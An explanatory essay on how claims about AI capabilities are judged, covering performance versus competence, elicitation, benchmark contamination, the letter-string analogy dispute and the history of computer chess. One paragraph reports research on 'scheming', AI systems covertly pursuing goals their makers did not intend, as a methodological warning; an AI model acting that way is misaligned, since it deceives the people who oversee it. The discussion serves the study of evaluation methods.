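# Asymmetric standards of evidence in claims about what AI systems can and cannot do

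## What a success or a failure on a test can show

Claims about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can and cannot do rest mostly on tests. A researcher gives a system some tasks, scores the answers and concludes that the system has or lacks an ability, such as reasoning by analogy or writing reliable software. Many of the tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Most of the systems now in dispute are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. These programs learn from huge collections of writing to predict the next piece of a text, and can then answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. Outside research, companies choose products by benchmark scores, and Reuel points out in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* that the European Union's AI Act mentions benchmarks as indicators of whether a model poses a "systemic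 risk", which brings its developer heavier obligations.

People infer an ability from a test score, and they often judge that inference more or less strictly depending on the answer they expect. Three patterns of argument recur. In the first, someone infers incapacity from a failure, as when a columnist concludes that chatbots cannot reason because one miscounted the letters in a word. In the second, someone infers capacity from a success, as when a headline writer claims that a model can do a lawyer's job because it passed a licensing exam. In the third, someone changes the test after seeing the result, as when a critic names chess as the mark of intelligence and, once a machine wins, decides that chess never required intelligence. This is called goalpost shifting when the person who replaces the test does not admit that the original claim failed. Enthusiasts do it too, for instance by redefining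 a breakthrough that did not arrive when they predicted.

Each of these moves can be reasonable. A failure is some evidence of inability, a success is some evidence of ability, and researchers have good reason to retire a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing. The mistake is to treat the evidence as stronger than it is, or to look for flaws in a test only when the result is unwelcome.

### Performance and competence

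Linguists and psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well a system did on a particular test under particular conditions, from competence, the underlying capacity that the test is meant to reveal. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. For example, a native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" makes an error of performance but still knows how English verbs work.

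A test result can mislead in either direction about what someone knows. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, give the example of two students. One cheats and passes the exam without knowing the subject, while the other knows the subject well but is anxious and fails.

Developmental psychologists often meet the anxious student's problem, because babies cannot explain what they know. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of gravity. Infants drop their favourite toys without appearing to worry about what will happen, but this may be due to poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity. When psychologists instead showed infants puppet shows, the infants stared measurably longer at objects that floated in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, as if the floating surprised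 them. Firestone borrows the term "species-fair" for comparisons that allow for such constraints, and argues that research comparing people with machines has neglected them.

For a machine, the constraints can be hard to spot, since many of them would not trouble a person. Such constraints are called auxiliary factors, which are things that affect the score but aren't part of the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment on grammar by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank. A tester can ask a model which is the better English sentence, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. Hu and Frank found that comparing probabilities often gives better results. Asking the question adds a difficulty, because the model must handle a request for a judgement as well as the grammar.

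Another auxiliary factor is the amount of computation that the tester allows. A model that has to answer at once may fail a problem that it solves when it can first write out intermediate steps, a practice known as chain of thought. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a student who fails a sum in her head but gets it right with pen and paper. They also report a case in which the model and the question stayed the same and only the amount of computation changed. An experimental model, which could repeat an internal processing step as often as the tester liked, had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because the "____ were too big". With few repetitions it favoured "jars", which makes no sense, but with more it settled on a sensible answer, "glow sticks".

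Elicitation is getting a system to show its best performance through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. A system is under-elicited when it is tested so poorly that its score falls well below what it can do. Researchers who measure hacking skills have run experiments on how large that gap can be.

### Why "it cannot" is harder to establish than "it can"

A capability is something a system can do under some stated, achievable conditions, whether or not it does so on a given occasion. A single fair success is therefore enough to show that a system can do a task. The claim that it cannot means that it would fail under every achievable set of conditions, including every wording of the question, every tool, every amount of thinking time, and all the combinations that nobody has tried.

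Negative claims can still be established, sometimes by proof. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal showing that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, cannot solve many sequential problems in a single pass. Few negative claims have stronger support, but even this one applies only to a single pass. Transformers can solve a wider range of problems when they are allowed to write intermediate steps.

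Where no proof exists, a tester can remove the most likely obstacle and see whether the failure persists. Chimpanzees who grow up among English speakers do not start speaking English, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So in the 1970s researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee they named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some vocabulary and short phrases but never acquired the rules for building sentences. Firestone thinks that because the difference persisted in a fairer test, we can feel safer in concluding that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. "Safer" seems right, because a negative conclusion of this kind gets stronger with each plausible alternative explanation that testers rule out, but never becomes quite as secure as a positive conclusion based on a single clean success.

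A single success shows that a system can do a task, but not how often it will succeed. A system that correctly repairs one program in fifty has the capability in a limited sense, yet it is too unreliable to repair payroll software unsupervised.

### How a success can mislead

The success also has to be fair, and the simplest way it can be unfair is through luck. A system that guesses at random on multiple-choice questions with four options gets about a quarter of them right.

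A more troublesome possibility is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Language models learn from much of the public internet, which includes a lot of test material, so a correct answer may be recall. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that this seems to happen rather often. She adds that even if the exact question hasn't leaked, a model may be able to piece together an answer from similar questions without having the general ability the test is meant to measure.

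A system can also reach the right answer for the wrong reason, by using a shortcut. Mitchell's group gave three advanced models a set of puzzles called ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and, in this study, state it in words. When people produced the correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time. The models did so about 70% of the time. Otherwise they gave a rule that was wrong, or one that fitted the examples but relied on an irrelevant feature, such as the numbers that stood for colours in the text version of the puzzle. Scores on the grids alone therefore overstated how well the models had grasped the concepts. With images instead of text, the models scored badly, but the scores could understate their grasp, because in some cases they stated the right rule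 and then got something like the dimensions of the grid wrong.

Even an honest, uncontaminated success may not show the ability that a test is supposed to measure. Psychologists call the degree to which a test measures that ability its construct validity. Reuel gives the example of GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. AI developers have presented GPQA scores as evidence of "graduate level reasoning", but Reuel doubts that the scores support this claim, because the benchmark covers only three fields and consists of choosing among given answers. A buyer might take the same score to mean that the model can write a research paper. Poor construct validity should make people as wary of low scores as of high ones, but they tend to forget this when they already distrust the system.

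### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts numbers on all this. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely, 50%, that a system has some ability and that it lacks it. Suppose also that a system with the ability would still fail this particular test 40% of the time, and that a system without it would fail 95% of the time. The system fails. The probability that it has the ability is now the share of all expected failures that come from able systems:

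(0.50 × 0.40) / (0.50 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.95) = 0.20 / 0.675 ≈ 30%

The failure is evidence against the ability, but it leaves nearly one chance in three that the system has it. If the testers do a poor job of elicitation, so that an able system would fail 80% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.40 / 0.875, or about a 46% chance that the system has the ability, and the observer learns almost nothing from the failure.

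The same calculation applies to a success. An able system succeeds on the fair test 60% of the time and an unable one 5% of the time, so a success raises the probability that the system is able from 50% to 0.30 / 0.325, or about 92%. If contamination lets an unable system succeed 40% of the time, a success raises that probability to only 0.30 / 0.50, or 60%.

| Conditions of the test | Able system succeeds | Unable system succeeds | Probability of ability after a success | Probability of ability after a failure |
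|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair test | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |
| Poor elicitation | 20% | 5% | 80% | 46% |
| Contamination | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

In every row, the strength of the evidence depends on how differently able and unable systems would behave. Poor elicitation makes a failure very weak evidence of inability, but it weakens a success much less. A system that passes a badly run test is still 80% likely to have the ability. Contamination weakens a success more than a failure.

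Repetition helps only if the attempts are independent. Five independent failures on the fair test would bring the probability down to about 1%. But if all five runs share one flaw, such as an output limit too short for the answer, the last four add almost nothing. The same is true of five successes on leaked questions. The percentages here are invented. In a real dispute, people mostly disagree about these rates, such as how often an able system would fail the test, and further experiments can address that disagreement.

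### Biases against machines and in their favour

Psychologists who study humans use the performance/competence distinction to question both good and bad scores. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who study language models apply it "almost exclusively" to good scores, looking for tricks behind a success but accepting a failure as proof of incapacity. They suspect that these researchers have a respectable motive, to counter the habit of seeing human qualities in machines, but object that one bias does not cure another. Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) makes a related observation about linguistics, where critics have used the distinction to dismiss language models as irrelevant to theories of language.

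Millière and Rathkopf do not count papers, so their phrase "almost exclusively" is an informed impression. Some of their best examples, including Hu and Frank's experiment, come from researchers who did examine failures carefully. The asymmetry they describe was probably common but not universal.

They name two biases that follow from it. Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that a system that fails a test of some ability always lacks that ability. Mechanistic chauvinism is the assumption that a system's success does not count if its method is unlike the human one. They argue against the second bias with the example of addition. A program that looks up memorised sums in a table is not competent at adding, because it fails on any sum that is not in the table. A network that has learned a general procedure is competent, even if no person adds that way. Competence should be judged by how general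 the method is, regardless of how closely it resembles the human one.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the bias of measuring animals or machines against an exaggerated picture of what people can do. In research on apes, this bias led sceptics to overlook that human children sat in a familiar caregiver's lap during the test, while chimpanzees faced strangers from behind Plexiglas. Buckner also warns that words such as "real" and "genuine" have no fixed empirical content, so a critic can demand more each time a machine meets the previous standard. He cites critics who held that "real" learning requires the learner to demonstrate the result from formal definitions, which would mean that children do not really learn to walk.

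Warnings about misreading a success are older. In 1904 the German public met Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. An official inquiry judged his abilities genuine, and he performed even when his trainer was absent, which seemed to rule out fraud. As Mitchell recounts, when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied the conditions, Hans failed whenever the questioner's face was hidden from him or the questioner was ignorant of the answer. Hans had learned to stop tapping when the questioner's expression made a tiny, involuntary change.

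*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) finds the same weakness in the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and produced "water bird" on first seeing a swan, which observers took as a new, meaningful combination. Researchers collected many such anecdotes but did not ask how often a striking combination would occur by chance. Some of them had raised the animals like their own children. When Herbert Terrace, who ran the project with the chimpanzee Nim, eventually recorded and analysed the sessions, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's longest "sentence", sixteen signs, was a string of repeated demands for an orange.

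Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote this history as a warning about research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its makers did not intend. They think researchers in this area rely too much on anecdote, use too few control conditions and talk too much about what models "want" or "know". They say they are asking for better methods because they take the danger seriously.

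Both camps can cite Nim's case, because Terrace's analysis exposed a false success and the use of sign language instead of speech guarded against a false failure. Researchers can check either kind of result in a similar way, by removing help that might explain a success or a hindrance that might explain a failure.

### The dispute over letter-string analogies

Researchers have been doing this to one another's results in a running argument about analogy puzzles. In one puzzle, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to say what i j k l changes to. Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. Other puzzles involve extending, repairing or sorting a sequence, or removing a repeated letter.

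Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such puzzles to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 did better overall. It also matched or beat people in most settings on the study's other kinds of analogy, including number puzzles that the researchers had invented so that the model could not have seen them. The researchers concluded that models like GPT-3 had acquired an "emergent" ability to solve analogies without specific training.

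Critics asked whether the model was reasoning or relying on its familiarity with the ordinary alphabet. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested GPT-3 with a made-up alphabet and larger steps between letters, and it did poorly. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, tested this more systematically. They shuffled 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, printed the new order above each puzzle, and gave the puzzles to 136 people and three models. Some puzzles used symbols instead of letters. People averaged 75%, and their accuracy was roughly the same across alphabets. The models did worse as the alphabets became less familiar, averaging 49% for GPT-3, 35% for GPT-3.5 and 45% for GPT-4. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that these models lacked the robustness and generality of human analogy-making.

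This was the right way for a sceptic to check the original success, but the conclusion also relied on inferring a missing competence from a failure. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) disputed that inference. It argued that working with a shuffled alphabet requires keeping track of each letter's position in a list, which takes counting, and language models were known to count badly. Webb, Holyoak and Lu therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run small programs. Without being told to, it often wrote code to look up the letters' positions, and its accuracy was then statistically indistinguishable from that of about 200 human participants. Without the code, it did significantly worse than people.

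The reply shows that GPT-4 could solve these puzzles under achievable conditions. It gives weaker evidence that difficulty with counting caused the earlier failures, because more than one thing changed between the two set-ups. The prompt in the version without code told GPT-4 to give only the answer, while the version with code let it reason at length first, so some of the gain may have come from the extra reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell had also checked whether the models could name the next or previous letter in a shuffled alphabet, and GPT-4 was right at least 93% of the time. A model that can name the next letter should not need to count to move one step, although it still has to keep some track of positions to sort or repair a whole sequence.

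Lewis and Mitchell then widened the test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), returning to the number puzzles, three-by-three grids with the last cell missing. When they moved the gap to another cell, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people scored 72% on the original puzzles and 77% on the altered ones. These puzzles involve no alphabet, so the counting explanation does not obviously apply. A different auxiliary factor may be responsible, since a gap at the end suits a system trained to continue a text, but someone would have to test that. They also found in the earlier team's data on story analogies that GPT-4 was right 89% of the time when the correct story came first and 61% when it came second, which is hard to reconcile with a firm grasp of the analogy. This time they stated their conclusion more narrowly. They had used only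 simple prompts with no worked examples, and they left chain of thought and newer reasoning models to future work.

*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five later models on the shuffled-alphabet puzzles. At its highest reasoning-effort setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the single-step puzzles and 97% of the double-step ones. People in the earlier research solved 51.5% of the double-step puzzles. At the low setting, GPT-5.4 solved 89% of the single-step puzzles. The weakest of the five models, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, solved 59% of the single-step puzzles and 30% of the double-step ones.

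So "language models cannot do this" turned out to be false as a claim about the technology, while "GPT-4 does this badly when it must answer at once" was true and still is. The new successes deserve the same scrutiny as the old ones. The puzzles and the code that generates them had been public for over two years by the time of the retest, and Long and colleagues used only one shuffled alphabet, so contamination could explain part of the scores. They also caution against reading the result as evidence of general reasoning ability.

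### Unequal conditions for people and models

In the letter-string dispute, both sides tried to give people and models the same puzzles. Sometimes, though, the conditions differ so much that the results can't be meaningfully compared. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, studied sentences with nested clauses, such as "the keys that the man near the doors holds are rusty". The reader has to match "are" with "keys" across the words in between. People did better than the models on the harder kinds of nesting.

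Andrew Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, noticed that the people had received instructions and substantial training before the test, while the models had received neither. When he gave large models a short prompt with a few examples, much less material than the people had received, they performed as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

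The objection that the examples taught the models the skill on the spot would also apply to the human training, and the benefit did not depend on the particular vocabulary or structures in the prompt. Lampinen's reanalysis of the human data suggests that people may have done no better than chance on the difficult sentences at first. A study that tested people the way it tested the models might have concluded that humans cannot process nested grammar.

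### When unequal standards are justified

Some double standards are sensible. An airline should demand more evidence that an engine is safe than that it is faulty, because using a faulty engine can kill people, while doubting a safe one only leads to an unnecessary inspection. The same goes for AI systems whenever crediting a system with an ability it lacks would do more or less harm than overlooking an ability it has.

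Under decision theory, it makes sense to act as though a system has an ability when the probability that it does exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the harm from wrongly crediting the ability and M is the harm from overlooking it. Suppose a laboratory worries that a model could help someone make a weapon, and considers overlooking that ability nine times as harmful as a false alarm. Its threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. In the worked example, the probability was still 30% after a failure on the fair test, so the laboratory should continue to treat the model as dangerous. A hospital that wants software to read scans may consider wrongly crediting the ability nine times as harmful as overlooking it, which gives a threshold of 90%. A success on the fair test gives a probability of 92%, just above that threshold, but a success on a contaminated test gives only 60%.

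The laboratory and the hospital can agree completely about what a result implies and differ only in how they act on it. The burden of proof in safety decisions works the same way. The arithmetic does not justify either in adjusting the probability itself, for instance by checking for contamination only when a model does well.

Both also need to declare the threshold before the results come in. Otherwise outsiders can't tell whether they are being cautious or changing the standard to suit the result. A hospital that announces a 90% threshold in January and rejects a product that scores 60% in June is being strict. If it accepts one supplier's product at 92% and then requires 99% from a rival, it should explain what changed in the costs.

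## Computer chess, 1957 to 1997

Herbert Simon named his tests in advance and gave himself a deadline. Simon was an economist and one of the founders of AI research, and on 14 November 1957 he gave a talk, written with his colleague Allen Newell, at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. In the published version, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), he predicted that within ten years:

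1. a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
2. a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints Simon's evidence at length. He cited a handful of programs. One had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Another, which Simon and Newell had written with J. C. Shaw, found proofs in logic. A computer at the University of Illinois composed music that "a competent judge" had described to Simon as aesthetically interesting. One machine played "a pretty fair game of checkers" (draughts), and several others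 could manage "the rudiments of chess". Simon admitted such examples were "still very few", but he told his audience that there were now machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

These programs were good evidence that computers could do some things people had thought required ingenuity, but they gave Simon little basis for predicting when a machine would get from the rudiments of chess to the world title. He needed to know how fast the programs were improving and how much harder each further step would be, and he had barely a year of results to go on. According to Hubert Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a program written at Los Alamos in 1956 had beaten a beginner on a reduced board of 36 squares, and in 1957 an IBM machine played two "passable amateur games" on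 a full one.

### How an unfinished program got its reputation

In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon described a more elaborate chess program of their own. They wrote that it was "not yet fully debugged" and that they could not say much about its behaviour, although it was "good in the opening". In another paper that year they said, "We have written a program that plays chess", and suggested that "only moderate extrapolation" separated existing programs from the problem-solving power they had predicted.

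Other people then repeated the claim with fewer qualifications. In 1959 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, told a symposium in New York that chess machines could answer a master's moves with the textbook replies until some point in the middle game. At the same symposium the philosopher Michael Scriven first said that machines "now play chess" and then claimed that they were "already capable of a good game". In October 1960 Newell, Shaw and Simon's program lost its last official game in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

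This history comes from Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who wanted to show that AI researchers exaggerated but also exaggerated a little himself. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, checked the sources for *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). Dreyfus had left out Wiener's next sentence, in which Wiener wrote that when the machines went wrong they would "go very wrong and commit absurdities". Wiener's point was that the machines were much weaker at chess than at checkers. Dreyfus also accused Simon of implying in a 1962 article that the chess prediction was almost fulfilled. Papert answered that the article was about rules for human players to follow, and that four months later Newell, Shaw and Simon frankly called the existing chess programs "mediocre".

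Papert didn't defend Scriven's remark, and he gave another example of a story that became exaggerated as it spread. In 1956 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, drew up some rules for a future geometry program. Researchers tried the rules by hand and arrived at an elegant proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. As people retold this, it became a story about a program that had found a new proof, and then about a computer that had invented one. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby eventually credited the proof to a different program and wrote that it settled for good whether a machine can produce anything new. Dreyfus pointed out that Pappus already knew the proof around the year 300, but he didn't notice that it hadn't come from a computer.

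### Dreyfus's argument for a boundary

Dreyfus began his paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, by describing a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" in game playing, problem solving and translation. Programmers had built a mechanical dictionary by 1954, for instance, but five US government agencies then spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting a usable translator. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained that researchers had quickly solved many problems, but only the easiest ones. The child's victory at chess fit the same pattern, and Dreyfus wrote that the only improvement in nine years seemed to be that machines now played badly on 64 squares instead of 36.

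Dreyfus then offered an explanation, based partly on a chess player who had thought aloud for Simon's research. The player began, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", before working through possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions before choosing a move, so the player could hardly have found the undefended rook by checking every piece and every possible defender. Dreyfus concluded that people first "zero in" on a promising area, guided by a vague awareness of the whole board, and then "count out" the consequences. Computers, he argued, can only count out, and in chess the possibilities multiply too fast for that. Programmers tried to reduce them with heuristics, rules of thumb for ignoring unpromising moves, but these either threw away good moves or left too many to examine.

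Dreyfus argued that better rules would not help because the concepts in them depend on one another. Whether a piece is in danger depends partly on who has the initiative and whether a forced checkmate is coming, and those depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. People escape this circle by making "danger" only as precise as the situation requires. Dreyfus thought that a digital computer must have everything definite from the start, so a chess program would eventually reach a limit that was "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice".

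On this basis he divided intelligent activity into four areas.

| Area | Dreyfus's examples | What he expected of digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memory games, word-by-word translation, trial and error in mazes | Success |
| Non-formal | Riddles, translating natural language, recognising varied or distorted patterns | No success |
| Simple formal | Nim, noughts and crosses, checkers, reading a typed page | Success |
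| Complex formal | Chess, go, proofs in the harder parts of mathematics | Success only to a small extent |

Checkers and chess both have exact rules, but Dreyfus put them in different areas. In checkers, he wrote, a player has only two kinds of move and must capture when possible, so a program can search far enough ahead to play well without ignoring any moves. A program by Arthur Samuel had beaten a former Connecticut champion in this way. In chess a program has to choose which moves to examine, and Dreyfus thought that choosing well required human abilities that computers lacked.

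Finally, he wrote that these difficulties suggested that the areas of intelligent activity "are discontinuous and that the boundary is near", and that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion". He argued that significant progress beyond the boundary would need an entirely different kind of computer, of which the human brain was the only known example. In the meantime, he recommended that people and computers work together, and remarked that a chess player who could ask a machine to count out the alternatives would be "a formidable opponent".

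Dreyfus had noticed a real pattern, and his account of how people play fits other research. *Mind over Machine* (2007), a history of the Deep Blue match by the science writer Barbara Hoekenga, describes experiments from 1938 by the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot, who found that the best players did not analyse more possibilities than those just below them, but picked out better ones. But that finding does not rule out a machine playing well by another method. The boundary therefore rested on nine years of poor results from a few small programs.

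### Papert's reply

Papert's main complaint was that Dreyfus decided a problem had no solution when one algorithm failed. He used the term "unthinkable fallacy" for declaring a procedure impossible because one cannot think how to carry it out. One example was Dreyfus's argument about a circle in which every term depends on every other. By the same reasoning, Papert wrote, nobody could solve the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, since x must be settled before y and y before x, yet the solution is x = 100 and y = 1. Programmers also routinely wrote definitions that refer to themselves. For example, the factorial of a number n is n times the factorial of n − 1, which causes no trouble because the chain stops at zero.

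Papert also objected that Dreyfus asked only whether computers could play chess, not how well or on what size of machine. Papert put the average number of legal moves at about 7 in checkers and 30 in chess. To look six moves ahead, counting each player's move separately, a program that examines everything must go through 7⁶, or about 118,000, sequences in checkers and 30⁶, or 729 million, in chess. A machine about 6,000 times as fast would make up the difference. No program could search checkers exhaustively to any great depth either. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore all the possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves", but with seven choices at each move, this means about 80,000 trillion sequences, which would take some 2,500 years at a million a second. Dreyfus may have meant only the occasional long run of forced moves, but chess has those too.

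The early failures also had a more ordinary explanation in bugs, which are an auxiliary factor in the terms used earlier. Papert was almost sure that the early chess programs were full of them, since they had played so few games. Dreyfus knew about the bugs, having quoted the phrase "not yet fully debugged" to embarrass the enthusiasts, but he then used the same program's loss to a child as a sign of what computers could not do.

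Papert's remaining charge was that Dreyfus compared machines with an idealised person, which he called the "superhuman human fallacy". Dreyfus had imagined someone betting on a horse race whose result might depend on an allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner. He argued that a computer cannot consider every such factor, so it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert replied that any human would sometimes do worse too, since nobody considers everything. He thought it would be fairer to compare a chess program with a human beginner who knew about as much.

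Most of the argument in Papert's memo holds up, although the memo is angry and at times insulting. Papert admitted that ambiguity was a serious problem for programs that dealt with speech, vision and language. He gave less attention to why the ten years in Simon's forecast had produced so much less than Simon expected. He mostly blamed shortages of money, computing power and skilled people, whereas Dreyfus saw a limit on computers as such. Papert's diagnosis was reasonable but easy to abuse, because an enthusiast can blame any failure on a lack of resources.

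### The philosopher against the machine

Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, had written a much stronger chess program, and Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play it. It beat him soundly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game, adding only a phrase from Dreyfus's 1965 paper: "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that this misrepresented him, because he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction.

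Dreyfus was right that the sentence described chess programs as they were in 1965. In full, it begins with "Still" and goes on to note that the world championship was only two years away. But the description was doubtful even then, since he had mentioned "passable amateur games" a few pages earlier. More importantly, he had used the weakness of chess programs to argue that the boundary was near, so he couldn't treat his description of it as a mere report when the programs improved. Dreyfus had also claimed that no digital computer could behave intelligently. Papert asked whether, if a machine did so tomorrow, Dreyfus would say that this claim had still been true when he made it.

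Papert then asked whether Greenblatt's program was one of the "significant developments" that Dreyfus had ruled out for digital computers. If Dreyfus said no, because the program played good tournament chess but was not world champion, then the limit he had set for computers lay beyond what most people can do, and researchers who hoped to match ordinary human ability were not deluding themselves. If he said yes, then his way of locating that limit had failed in the case he had discussed most, and nobody had reason to trust it elsewhere.

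Dreyfus based his claims about the limits of computers in chess, everyday language and perception on slow progress and his impression of how people think. Giving up only the chess claim would have left the others resting on the same kind of evidence. The game was also limited evidence for Papert's side, since it showed that a computer could beat an amateur but left open whether one would ever beat a champion.

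### From Levy's bet to Deep Blue

Some people in this dispute agreed on a test. In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, played a friendly game at a conference party in Edinburgh against John McCarthy, the Stanford professor who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". Levy won. In Levy and Newborn's *The Levy Bet* (1982), Levy recalls that McCarthy said a computer program would be able to beat him within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that it would not, and McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, each took half of the bet.

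McCarthy bet on much less than Simon had predicted, since Levy was far from being world champion, but Levy still won the bet in 1978, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. The bet worked well as a test because the two sides had agreed beforehand on an opponent and a deadline, so neither could later claim to have meant something else. It also gave no one reason to read ten years of failure as a permanent limit, since Levy had bet only that no computer would beat him by 1978.

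Experts were still divided in 1984, when a panel at a computing conference could not agree on whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player. Five years later, two machines from Carnegie Mellon University, Hitech and Deep Thought, each defeated a respected grandmaster.

In 1989 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, won a two-game match against one of the machines that led to IBM's Deep Blue. Afterwards, in remarks quoted by Hoekenga, he argued that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and "know everything about history and literature and people", which he considered impossible. Like Simon, Kasparov was treating chess as a sample of general intelligence. Simon expected machines to master chess and went on to expect the same of everything else, whereas Kasparov concluded that they could not master chess because he thought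 everything else was out of reach.

Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 but lost the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½–2½. In the second game he offered a pawn, expecting the computer to take it, as chess programs usually did. Deep Blue declined it and kept attacking, and Kasparov resigned. The next day, people following on the internet showed that he could have drawn. He began to hint, without real evidence, that a human had helped the machine. He apparently found that easier to believe than that the computer had declined a pawn. The next three games were drawn. In the sixth, he made an early mistake and resigned after 19 moves.

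Deep Blue won one match by a single point against a rattled opponent. That is strong evidence that a computer could beat the world champion under tournament conditions, which was the point in dispute, but weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player.

### How the machine won

Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At that rate it could have searched all the six-move sequences in the earlier calculation in about four seconds, which shows how much Dreyfus missed by leaving out the machine's speed. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, stunned by the result, credited "brute calculating ability".

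Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata disagreed with him in the same article. They pointed out that Deep Blue had only doubled in speed since losing in 1996. After discarding weak moves, the program had four or five continuations to consider at each step, so looking one move further ahead took four or five times the work. Doubling the speed therefore let it look at most about half a move further. Yet grandmasters had noticed a great change in how the machine played. Simon and Munakata attributed this mainly to better chess knowledge, including an ability to value the same feature differently in different kinds of position. A bishop, for instance, might be worth more with one arrangement of pawns than with another.

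Simon had argued for forty years that knowledge mattered more than speed, and he and Munakata were partly inferring what IBM had changed. But their arithmetic is sound, and if they were right, their explanation is a more direct answer to Dreyfus than Deep Blue's speed is. Deep Blue was a digital computer that adjusted its judgement to the context in chess, the game for which Dreyfus had said this would end in a loop. Seirawan can still be right about why a computer could compete at that level, since a machine that searched only a hundred positions per move, as people do, would have needed far better judgement than Deep Blue had.

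### Grading the predictions

Simon's deadline for chess was 1967, so he was wrong by thirty years. In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport asked him for the reference, and in their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again, for the same reasons. This is too generous, because if "within ten years" can mean forty, almost nothing could have counted against him. He deserves credit for seeing that a computer would one day beat the champion when many people thought it never would, and AI has since proved important new theorems too, but he had predicted both by 1967.

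Early optimism of this kind also hurt the field. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes how confident forecasts in the 1960s were followed by very negative official reviews in Britain and the United States in 1973, and then by sharp cuts in funding.

Dreyfus's boundary was also wrong, and not only for chess. He had said that digital computers could not translate natural language, which they now do routinely. He had also said that significant progress would need a different kind of machine, but machine translation improved when researchers turned to neural networks that learn from examples, and these run on digital computers. His defenders can argue that he was right about the limits of rule-based methods. Mitchell explains that the expert systems of the 1980s, which relied on rules written by human experts, broke down in unfamiliar situations because the experts depended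 on knowledge they weren't conscious of.

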